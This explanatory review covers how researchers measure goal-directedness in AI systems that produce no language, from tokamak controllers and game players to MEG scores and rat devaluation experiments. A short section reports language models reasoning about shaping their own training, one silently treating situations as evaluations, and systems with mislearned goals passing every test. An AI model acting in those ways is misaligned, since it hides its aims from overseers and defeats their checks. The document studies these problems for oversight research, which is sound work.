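# Detecting goal-directedness in AI systems that produce no language

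## What is a goal in a system that cannot state one?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which one can explain a system's behaviour by saying that it promotes some outcome. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence want to measure it because many of the harms they fear involve a system that competently pursues something its designers never intended. With a chatbot, an overseer (the engineer, auditor or regulator who checks the system) can at least begin by asking what it is trying to do. But many AI systems produce only moves, control signals, predictions or rankings. For these non-language systems, the overseer can study only what the system does and the numbers inside it.

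Game players are the oldest kind of AI system that produces no language. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, contains a network that takes in a position and returns a score for every legal move. Controllers run machinery. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin et al., 2025) describes a network that controls the magnetic coils on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field for fusion research. The network reads the machine's magnetic sensors and sends new commands to the coils every 250 microseconds. Scientific predictors estimate facts about nature. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns the likely positions of its atoms.

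A chess move changes the position the program faces next, and a coil command changes the plasma. AlphaFold's prediction does not change the protein, so it is much less clear that "pursue" applies to AlphaFold at all.

### Networks, policies and rewards

All of these systems rely on neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure sets the constants in the chain, called weights. The small DIII-D network takes in 132 numbers, multiplies and adds them to get 256 intermediate numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and combines the results into 18 commands. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and no engineer assigned a meaning to any of them. They change with each new sensor reading, while the weights stay fixed after training.

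Researchers find out what information activations carry by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from them. For example, one could record the 256 numbers for several thousand plasma states, label each state by whether the plasma touches the wall, and train the probe on half of the data. If the probe then classifies the other half correctly, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers overwrite some of the numbers mid-computation to resemble those for a plasma touching the wall, and check whether the network's commands change accordingly.

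Game-playing systems and controllers commonly learn by reinforcement learning. The system acts, a formula called the reward function scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. For DIII-D, the reward was 1 when the plasma's shape matched the target shape and fell towards 0 as the two diverged. Training produces a policy, the rule that turns what the system observes into an action. Subbotin and colleagues trained theirs in a simulator, using a second network that predicted future reward, and then moved only the policy to the real machine. The policy was frozen there, meaning it no longer learned, and the reward function was no longer used. Anything the policy pursues on the tokamak therefore has to come from its weights and its sensor readings.

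AlphaFold's training compared the structures it predicted with structures that laboratories had measured. There were no actions to reward, because AlphaFold took none. In both this kind of training and training by reward, the score that training pushes the system to raise is called the training objective.

### Objective, performance and goal

The training objective, good performance, and a goal that the trained system pursues are different things, though they are easy to confuse. A more recent fusion controller illustrates the difference. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a network to control a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The network had to grow a small plasma that started against the inner wall and bring it into a "diverted" state, in which the magnetic field holds it clear of the wall. At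 every step, the controller earned a reward between 0 and 1 for staying close to a set of target values. A controller that never attempted the transition would still earn a sizeable reward for holding the plasma steady, so the designers added a bonus of one full point per step once the plasma had made the transition. Without that bonus, the training objective would have been a poor match for what they wanted.

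The controller's performance does not show whether it has a goal. Over 1,024 simulated test scenarios, the finished controller reached the diverted state in 86 per cent of cases and still held it at the end in 58 per cent. In scenarios with the highest target plasma currents, it reached that state in only 59 per cent. These figures would be the same whether the controller steers towards the diverted state or runs through a set of learned responses that happen to lead there.

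The evidence about the controller's goal is thinner. Engineers call the controller "goal-conditioned", but this means only that the target values are among its inputs. Around the transition, it stretched the plasma vertically much faster than the targets required, as did almost every version the team trained. Adishchev and colleagues argue that the model "optimizes the smoothness of the transition and the plasma stability". They infer this goal from behaviour, and they may be right. But they also note that the bonus makes the other targets matter less at that moment, which suggests a rival hypothesis that the controller aims to get the bonus as early as it can, and stretching the plasma is the quickest way to do so. In the three runs they describe in detail, the diverted shape formed at a plasma current of about 100 kiloamperes whatever the final target, which is also the threshold above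 which the bonus becomes available. The physics of the machine might also explain this coincidence. Separating the two hypotheses would require a situation in which the smoothest transition and the earliest one call for different commands.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent that learned from a reward function may not internalise that function as its goal. Training favours whatever behaviour scored well under the training conditions. That behaviour could come from a policy that pursues the reward, a policy that pursues something correlated with the reward during training, or a set of habits with no goal.

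This matters most in conditions that the designers never tested. When Subbotin and colleagues ran one of their controllers on a plasma with more heating than its reference case, the centre of the plasma stayed on target but its outer edge drifted noticeably towards the wall. The drift looks like a lapse of skill. It was visible in the measurements, and controllers trained with a different treatment of plasma temperature and density later did better. A system that had learned a different goal from the intended one could be harder to catch, because it would pass every test in which the two goals require the same actions. When they required different actions, it would competently pursue the wrong goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, therefore treat goal-directedness as "a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI".

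### The intentional stance

Much of the work on this problem starts from an idea in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one traces the flow of energy through the circuits, which is possible in principle but impractical. From the design stance, one assumes that the program works as written and follows its instructions through to the move. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, in which one treats the machine as having certain information and goals, works out the most rational move given both, and predicts that move. A chess player can do this without knowing anything about computers.

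The same reasoning covers animals. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which hole it will choose. Computer scientists write the ascribed goal as a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that an observer uses to explain a system's behaviour. For a mouse and a piece of cheese, MacDermott and colleagues use +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not, and they build a formal measure from how well such a ranking predicts what the mouse does. A utility function can look just like a reward function, but engineers write a reward function before training to shape the system, while an observer proposes a utility function afterwards and should drop it if it predicts badly.

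Dennett calls the choice of stance "pragmatic" and says that a person who refuses to treat the computer as having goals can "accept its checkmates". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the stance as a strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further and argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what it does, that is at least good evidence that the system really is an agent. An overseer can put off choosing between these readings for some time, because under both the first thing to check is whether the goal predicts the behaviour.

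A more pressing difficulty is that the intentional stance ascribes information and goals together, and assumes rationality in order to do so. Suppose a chess program leaves its queen open to capture. It may be setting a trap, it may have missed the threat, or it may have a goal other than checkmate. An observer can keep almost any hypothesis about the program's goal by changing the hypothesis about its information. Dennett admitted this circularity. For living things, he appealed to natural selection. Evolved creatures mostly respond to their surroundings in ways that favour survival and reproduction, so an observer knows roughly which goals to try first. An AI system's training objective also gives an observer a first guess, but inferring the system's goal from that objective assumes that the system pursues it, which is what is in doubt. Mathematics alone does not single out one interpretation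 either. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) starts from the premise that there are, in general, many different ways to interpret a given system as an agent.

### Evidence from behaviour and evidence from inside

An observer who adopts the intentional stance relies on behavioural evidence, which is about which outputs follow which inputs. Mechanistic evidence comes from the weights and activations, and concerns how the network arrives at those outputs. The observer can gather either kind by watching or by intervening, which means deliberately changing one part of a system or its environment to see what else changes. For example, the observer can intervene on the mouse's environment by moving the cheese, or on the network itself by overwriting an activation.

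Systems that produce no language are in some ways convenient to test for goals. A frozen policy does not learn from its tests, so an engineer can restart a simulator from the same state as often as necessary and change one thing at a time, a degree of control few psychologists have had over a subject. Adishchev and colleagues ran their 1,024 scenarios with fixed weights and no randomness in the controller's choices.

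Neither behavioural nor internal evidence is enough by itself. A finite record of behaviour fits more than one goal, as with the stretched plasma. A probe may find that a network represents the distance to some target even though that representation has no influence on the action. The case is stronger when a goal predicts behaviour in new conditions and editing an internal quantity changes the behaviour in the expected way.

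### What language gives an overseer

Overseers of language models have all of this and more. The first addition is written reasoning, the text that many models produce before answering. Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, relied on it for the finding they report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They were reviewing transcripts from standard evaluations of the language model GLM-5.3. In some of them, the model reasoned about how its present actions might shape future models through training. For example, it considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models.

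Such reasoning is worrying because a model with bad goals could use it to behave well during training, keep its goals unchanged, and act on them afterwards. In the transcripts, though, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that it took to be its developers'. Researchers could hardly have learned this from a log of its actions, because a model that avoids a bad action for fear of reinforcing it acts the same as one that avoids it for any other reason. By reading many transcripts, Højmark and Newman could also guess that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. If a chess network somehow acquired a comparable disposition, researchers would have only a list of moves to study.

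An overseer can also question a language model. The answers may be false, and the model may be unable to report its own workings accurately, but even a false answer is a specific claim that further tests can contradict. A coil controller can't answer questions, so the overseer has to come up with every hypothesis alone.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing concern at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere that models will do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. This is one of Lindsey's reasons for turning to methods that inspect activations directly. The change brings the oversight of language models somewhat closer to that of non-language systems, which have never produced written reasoning for overseers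 to read.

Language helps even there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that turns a language model's activations into readable text. One network converts an activation into a description, a second converts the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for recovering the original. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even legible. Still, in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions indicated that the model was sometimes treating its situation as an evaluation without saying so, and the team checked such findings by independent methods.

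Both networks in that tool start out as copies of the model under study. They can write because that model can, and its activations are already related to words. A copy of the DIII-D controller would produce 18 coil commands instead of text. One could try to train a separate language model to describe the controller's 256 activations, but it would have to learn from scratch how they relate to words, and a person would still have to check its descriptions against the plasma. Probes and edits don't need a link to language, and they work the same way on a controller's activations as on a chatbot's.

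## How far can behaviour alone show that a system pursues a goal?

An overseer who wants to know what goal a coil controller is pursuing can start from a log of the sensor readings and the network's commands at each moment. Since 2018, several research groups have tried to use such logs to score goal-directedness. Most follow Dennett in crediting a system with a goal only to the extent that the goal helps predict its behaviour. But a prediction can only be judged against some alternative, and the scores depend heavily on which alternative the researchers choose.

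### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same system. A device description is a rule that gives an output for every input. An agent description names something that the system maximises, and leaves the observer to work out which outputs would maximise it. One can say that a thermostat heats whenever the temperature is too low, or that it aims to keep the temperature near the setting, and the two descriptions are about equally long. The move-choosing network inside AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is as reactive as a thermostat, because it maps a board position to a move without any search. But its device description is a huge list of weights, while the goal of winning at Go can be written in one line.

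The comparison uses Bayes' rule. The observer starts with even odds, works out how probable the observed actions would be under each description, and gets

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) ÷ [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

Each description covers a family of hypotheses, so its probability is a weighted average over the family. This averaging penalises a large family for its flexibility, because the total weight is divided among more hypotheses.

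To test this, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small walled grid containing four coloured balloons. In their device family, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons). There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, so the family contains about 280 trillion sets of rules. In the agent family, the triangle heads for one of the four balloons by a shortest route and sometimes takes a wrong step. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each trajectory's probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

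| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Setting off for one balloon, then turning to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
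| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the gap amounts to odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of the agent. Even the long detour to the blue balloon is classified as an agent's work, because that balloon is so hard to reach by accident. The random walk was classified as a device with 92 per cent probability, although neither description predicted it well, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses it is given.

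Whether a system is classed as an agent or a device can depend on which goals and types of agent are considered. For the triangle that seemed to change goals midway, Orseau and colleagues used a family of agents whose goals can switch. With fixed goals, the agent's figure would have been 92.1, and the triangle would have been classed as a device. The wall-follower raises a similar doubt. Its behaviour could be described as pursuing a goal of avoiding walls, though a reflex to turn right at a wall is a simple enough explanation. The calculation could not have favoured that goal, however well it fitted, because it was not among the four considered.

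One could try to avoid this problem by including every rule and every goal that a computer program can express, and giving longer programs less weight. But a program that plans its way to a goal is itself a rule from inputs to outputs, so anything that can be described as an agent can also be described as a device. The device description is longer only by the fixed length of the planner, which hardly matters on a long record. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider also giving less weight to programs that take longer to run. The agent description's planning time is not counted, however, so almost everything may then look like an agent, and they suggest a heavier penalty on the length of the goal to compensate. They call the resulting probability subjective, and Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind is objective.

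### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. It doesn't need a family of goalless models for comparison. In their worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor and sees cheese at one end or the other.

The observer first chooses the variables. The decision variable is which way the mouse goes, and the target variable is whether it gets the cheese. The utility function is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

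Next, the observer works out how a mouse with that goal would behave at different levels of skill. For each attainable average utility, the observer finds the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, with entropy as the measure of randomness. Maximising entropy keeps the hypothesis "this mouse wants cheese and is fairly good at getting it" free of further assumptions, such as a liking for the left side. For a single decision, these policies all make the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it takes the better action more reliably.

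Finally, the observer picks the β that best predicts the real mouse, and subtracts what chance would have achieved:

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ln p(action taken) − ln(1/n)]

Here p is the probability that the model policy gave to the action, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all the system's decisions.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best-fitting β is ln 2, because exp(ln 2) is 2, exp(−ln 2) is ½, and 2 ÷ (2 + ½) is 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, which is −0.50. A coin flip would give ln ½, or −0.69. So MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable once β is infinite, so it gets the full score of 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 nats, and the first mouse gets little more than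 a quarter of that.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident and a negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score can be made negative for policies that do worse than chance.

### What MacDermott and colleagues proved

Multiplying a utility function by a constant, or adding one to it, leaves MEG unchanged. MEG adapts a technique from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. The obvious way to reuse that technique, with β fixed at 1, would make the result depend on the scale of the utilities. The average log-probability for the perfect mouse would be −0.13 if cheese is worth +1 and −0.018 if it is worth +2 (with the penalty doubled as well), so the mouse would seem keener on cheese only because the observer chose larger numbers. MEG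 avoids this by fitting β afresh for each utility function, so doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the same policy.

MEG also has a lower bound of zero, which is the score of a policy that chooses uniformly at random, and an upper bound equal to the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of available actions. A system reaches the upper bound if it follows the only optimal policy for the utility function, or the only worst one. This bound grows with the number of decisions and actions, from 0.69 nats for one choice between two actions to 13.9 for ten choices between four actions. The score can be read as how much evidence there is that the policy is goal-directed rather than random. A longer task gives more chances to collect evidence, so a higher score on a longer task does not by itself mean that the system is more goal-directed.

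If a system's decisions have no effect on a variable, its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) with respect to that variable is zero. Every policy attains the same utility, so the most random policy that attains it is the uniform one, and assuming the goal predicts the system's decisions no better than chance. AlphaFold's predictions, for instance, don't affect a protein's real shape, so its MEG is zero for any utility function over that shape.

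The last theorem concerns what MacDermott and colleagues call pseudo-terminal goals. Suppose a system's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate state, and that the decisions carry no further information about the outcome once that state is known. Then the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the outcome. An overseer may therefore need only a short record to detect such a system, because one that is working towards something next week must already look goal-directed towards something tomorrow. But the score cannot distinguish a system that pursues the intermediate state for its own sake from one that pursues it only as a means to the outcome.

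### The CliffWorld experiments

Most systems of interest make many decisions in a row. For these, MacDermott and colleagues use an algorithm that works backwards from the last decision and values each action on the assumption that later choices will be imperfect to the degree set by β. They then raise β if the real system achieves more utility on average than the model policy, and lower it if the system achieves less. Because there is only one peak, this procedure finds it.

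When the overseer has no particular goal in mind, the algorithm also has to search for the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues represent this function with a small neural network that assigns a value to each state, and they adjust the network and β together. The search can miss the best combination, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

Both versions were tested in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff lies along the top row between the two. On three moves in ten, wind carries the system one square further up than intended. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

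One experiment tested policies that choose at random with a set probability and otherwise act optimally, raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.9. At 0.1, the policy scored 2.4 nats for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function that the search could find. At 0.5, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. From 0.7 upwards both were close to zero, because no utility function over states explains a policy that is mostly random.

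In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used only optimal policies but made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Best score found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward falls by about half as the goal gets larger, although it rises slightly at the end. Many policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. The score for an unknown utility function stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that assigns value only to those squares predicts its path more precisely than the true reward does. This makes it harder to infer a system's goal from the best-scoring utility function,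 since here a narrower function outscores the designers' reward, which is known exactly. Determining which of several well-fitting goals a system has learned is a separate problem.

There are two other reasons to treat these numbers with caution. First, the search in the top row found 34.3 when it should have found at least 37.8, because the true reward is itself a function of the state. The search therefore does fall short in practice, even on forty squares. Second, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 2.4 in the noise experiment once a tenth of its choices were random. A likely reason is the cliff. MEG's model policies make minor mistakes often and ruinous ones rarely, while a policy with random slips makes both equally often, so it goes over the edge more than a policy that is good at avoiding the cliff should. If that is right, a slightly erratic controller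 could get a very low score when measured against its own reward function, although at least nine in ten of its actions were the best available.

### Optimal for many rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a measure that is easier to compute. Any behaviour is optimal for some contrived reward function, so finding one that fits is weak evidence of a goal. They instead score a policy by the probability of getting it by optimising for a randomly drawn reward function, divided by the probability of getting it by picking actions at random. In a stricter version, the random reward functions are sparse, meaning that only a few states or moves carry any reward. Sparseness is a proxy for simplicity, and a policy that is optimal for a sparse reward usually has to account for rewards several steps ahead.

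Neither probability is practical to calculate directly, so Xu and Rivera generate many policies of each kind and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier assigns probability p to a policy having come from an optimised reward, the policy's score is p ÷ (1 − p). A policy with p = 0.8 therefore scores 4.

One study generated 10,000 small worlds with ten states and four actions, found the optimal policy for a random reward in half of them, and assigned random policies in the rest. The best clue that a policy had been optimised was whether it ever stayed in the same state. Optimised policies did so less often and passed through states with more exits, which fits earlier theoretical work on why optimal policies tend to keep their options open. But the same clues were not enough to distinguish policies optimised for sparse rewards from those optimised for dense ones. In worlds where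 actions had random effects, the optimal policies for 10,000 different rewards were nearly all different, which left little to distinguish them from random policies.

The method did worse in a larger environment. In Taxi, a standard environment with 500 states in which a cab picks up and delivers a passenger, the classifiers could tell sparse-reward from dense-reward policies on data like their training data. Xu and Rivera then took policies that had learned the actual taxi task and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that the cab got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the altered policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera count this as a failed test and call their Taxi results inconclusive overall. Such a classifier learns whatever distinguishes its two sets of examples, which may not be the pursuit of a goal.

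### Unable or unwilling?

The mouse that reaches the cheese four times in five might have a poor nose, or it might not care much for cheese. MEG gives it 0.19 in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures of this sort confuse goal-directedness with competence, and they include MEG in the criticism, although Everitt helped to write that paper too. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal:

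GD = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance at full capability − random performance)

If a system would earn 10 points by choosing at random and 20 by fully using its abilities, but earns 15, its goal-directedness score is one half. A clumsy system that fully uses its abilities scores 1.

Nobody can observe how a system would perform at full capability, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting a task into parts. In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every reading has an error of about 10 per cent. In a separate test, the model only has to report the height of a single block. Everitt and colleagues used its errors in that test to simulate the towers that a builder with errors of that size would choose. If the model's real towers are shorter than the simulated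 ones, it has not used its full capability.

Most of the models tested in spring 2025 did worse than their separate skills allowed. Every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. On a different task, planning and building two towers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes but were rated almost fully goal-directed, because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. A performance score alone would not show whether a model's mistakes came from limited skill or from failing to use the skill it had.

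Everitt and colleagues set out the assumptions behind the method. The system must understand how the parts of the task fit together, or poor planning will look like a lack of effort. The parts must also demand less commitment than the whole, because a system that makes little effort on them too will appear less capable than it is, and therefore more committed. The score measures only pursuit of the goal in the instructions, not of any other goal the system might have.

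The formula does not require language, but the procedure is harder to carry out on a controller. One can ask a language model to measure a single block, whereas a frozen policy that has learned one task may have no input for such a request. With the EAST fusion controller, engineers could at least set the targets so that nothing else changes, test how well it holds the plasma's height, and compare the result with its performance during the transition. However, a poor result on the isolated test might only mean that training never included such a situation.

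A record of failure is ambiguous for the same reason. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that outside constraints can keep a system from outcomes it would otherwise bring about. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, when they had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in mazes of different sizes. The share of its steps that were optimal fell steadily as the mazes got larger and had more walls. If that share measured goal-directedness, the model would be less goal-directed in a larger maze. The model's performance did not change significantly when Arghal and colleagues rotated or mirrored a maze, which doesn't change its difficulty.

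### From small grids to working machines

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG is hard to use in practice, because an observer can't compute it from a log alone. Predicting what a cheese-loving mouse would do requires knowing where each move leads, so the observer must be able to run other policies in the system's environment. Fusion engineers have simulators for this, but the score can only be as accurate as the simulator. An outside auditor of a commercial recommender would usually have neither a simulator nor permission to experiment on the users.

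The amount of computation required is a further obstacle. The CliffWorld experiments ran on a laptop, but MacDermott and colleagues expect that the calculation may be intractable when states have many dimensions. Applying it to the DIII-D controller would require approximations at every stage.

Researchers working with larger non-language systems have more often measured something narrower, whether a policy responds to a goal that its operators supply. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) defines goal sensitivity, which reflects how much better a policy reaches a goal when given that goal as input than when given a different one. Like MEG, goal sensitivity is zero in an environment that the system cannot influence, and it is low for a policy that ignores the goal it is given.

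In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated wheeled robot drives through a U-shaped maze while one part of the system supplies a direction towards the goal. Three frozen policies, tested on 42 pairs of start and goal with four starting headings each, succeeded in 45.8 per cent of runs. When the researchers reversed the direction, success fell to 0.2 per cent. In a second task, where the robot had to push a puck to a target, the reversal cut success from 35.9 to 2.9 per cent, although the robot still touched the puck often. The policies clearly use the direction they receive. But a device in Orseau's sense, with a rule for following the supplied direction, would pass the same test, so the result is little help in judging whether the policies pursue anything that their operators did not supply.

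Simulated life forms can seem goal-directed even though nobody gives them a goal. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) studies a creature in Lenia, a computer simulation in which patterns of activity move about and hold their shape. Lenia meets many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness, such as reaching the same end state from different starting points, but so does a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The study proposes ranking systems by how complex their landscape of stable end states is, and leaves open whether that could support a general measure.

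### The choice of variables

MEG depends heavily on which variables the observer measures. If the set of utility functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. The same applies to a coil controller and its commands, so the observer has to choose a variable further downstream, such as the position of the plasma.

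If the observer leaves out the variable that the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. A controller that takes its targets as inputs may look aimless when measured only against the plasma's final shape, because it steers towards a different shape each time. The pattern appears when the targets are included among the variables. Arghal and colleagues found a subtler case when they placed a key in a maze with no door to unlock. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it also picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and when it strayed from the best path, 75 per cent of the stray steps went towards the key. An observer who measured only progress to the goal square would have counted those steps as errors.

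A low score therefore means only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' tastes. An overseer who suspects this would need some measurement of those tastes before the score could provide evidence of it.

### Changed conditions

All of these scores describe behaviour under the conditions in which it was observed. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that changing the system's environment and measuring again might reveal that a utility function only happens to coincide with the real goal, but they leave this to later work.

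Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved that there is a limit on what behaviour can reveal about a system, however long an observer watches it. The limit holds even when the observer knows what the system is maximising, the system always picks the action it expects to be best, and its expectations about the effects of its actions are correct in the conditions where the observer watches it. But the observer does not know the system's world model, the causal assumptions from which it derives those expectations.

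Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In the observed population, treatment A succeeds in 40 per cent of patients and treatment B in 60 per cent. Success also depends on blood pressure. Suppose the system must then treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything in the original data, including how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs under each treatment. One model predicts that A would succeed in 20 per cent of the new patients and B in 80 per cent, while the other predicts 80 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. A system with the first model would therefore prescribe B to the new patients and a system with the second would prescribe A, even though the two systems behave identically before those patients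 arrive.

An observer can sometimes rule out at least one action in the changed environment. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when this is possible, which the observer can check from the original data. The medical example does not meet it. Broadly, a system is more likely to meet the condition if the new circumstances were already common in the observed data. If they were rare, as the circumstances that most worry an overseer often are, the observer will tend to be unable to rule out any action.

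## How are goals tested in animals, which cannot report them either?

When a rat presses a lever for food, an observer can record what it did but not why, as with a coil controller. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) gives the example of a person who flicks a light switch on entering a dark room. The person may want light to read by, or may do it out of habit and keep doing it after the switch has broken. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists disagreed about which of these a lever press resembles. Followers of Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, so the animal needs no idea of what the response will bring. Edward Tolman thought that animals act on an expectation of the outcome. Both accounts predict that a hungry rat will press, so watching more rats press could not show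 which was right.

Around 1980, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to separate goal-directed actions from habits by changing how much a rat values the food and keeping everything else the same. Psychologists who use such tests call an action goal-directed only if it depends both on knowing that the action produces the outcome and on currently wanting that outcome. A habit is a response that the situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. This standard is stricter than the behavioural scores, since a mouse that always runs to the cheese gets the top MEG score even if it follows the smell only out of habit.

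### Outcome devaluation

Adams and Dickinson (1981) first trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, while the other kind arrived for free. The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one kind of pellet, until they refused it (Perez and Dickinson, 2019, *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*). For some rats this was the kind they had worked for, and for others it was the free kind. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it delivered nothing.

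Rats pressed the lever less if they had developed an aversion to the pellets they had worked for than if they had developed an aversion to the free ones. To do this, they had to combine two facts learned on separate occasions, that pressing produced this food and that this food was now repellent. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, because no pellets came.

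An earlier experiment by Adams had failed to find any such effect, and he suspected that the rats' training was the reason. In 1982 he let some rats earn 100 rewards and others 500, with every press rewarded. He then gave half of each group an aversion to the food by letting them eat it and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The other half received harmless saline injections and no food beforehand. In the test without food, the averse rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less than their controls, while those that had earned 500 pressed as much as theirs.

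The long-trained rats had acquired the aversion. When Adams let the lever deliver food again, the averse rats in both groups pressed less than the controls. Even a pure habit would weaken once pressing brought nauseating food, so this second test shows only that the devaluation worked. The test without food shows whether the animal uses what it has learned. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) found the same pattern in rats with an aversion to sucrose, which pressed as much as controls while no sucrose arrived and less once it did.

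Adams's other experiments, as Nelson describes them, suggest that habits depend on more than repetition. Rats that pressed about 500 times for only 100 rewards remained sensitive to devaluation if their training took two days, but became insensitive if it took ten. In another experiment, one group received nine sessions of free food with the levers withdrawn before earning its last 50 rewards. These rats had earned no more food by pressing than a group that stayed sensitive, yet devaluation did not affect them. Exposure to the food had apparently helped make them insensitive.

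The reward schedule also affects whether devaluation reduces pressing. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food, so pressing faster brings more. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing beyond a certain speed brings no more food. Dickinson and colleagues found in 1983 that devaluation reduced pressing in ratio-trained rats but not in interval-trained ones, even when a press was equally likely to produce food in both groups. To explain this, Perez and Dickinson propose that goal-directed control grows with the correlation an animal experiences between its rates of action and reward. Rats that choose between two levers for two foods can stay sensitive to devaluation even on interval schedules.

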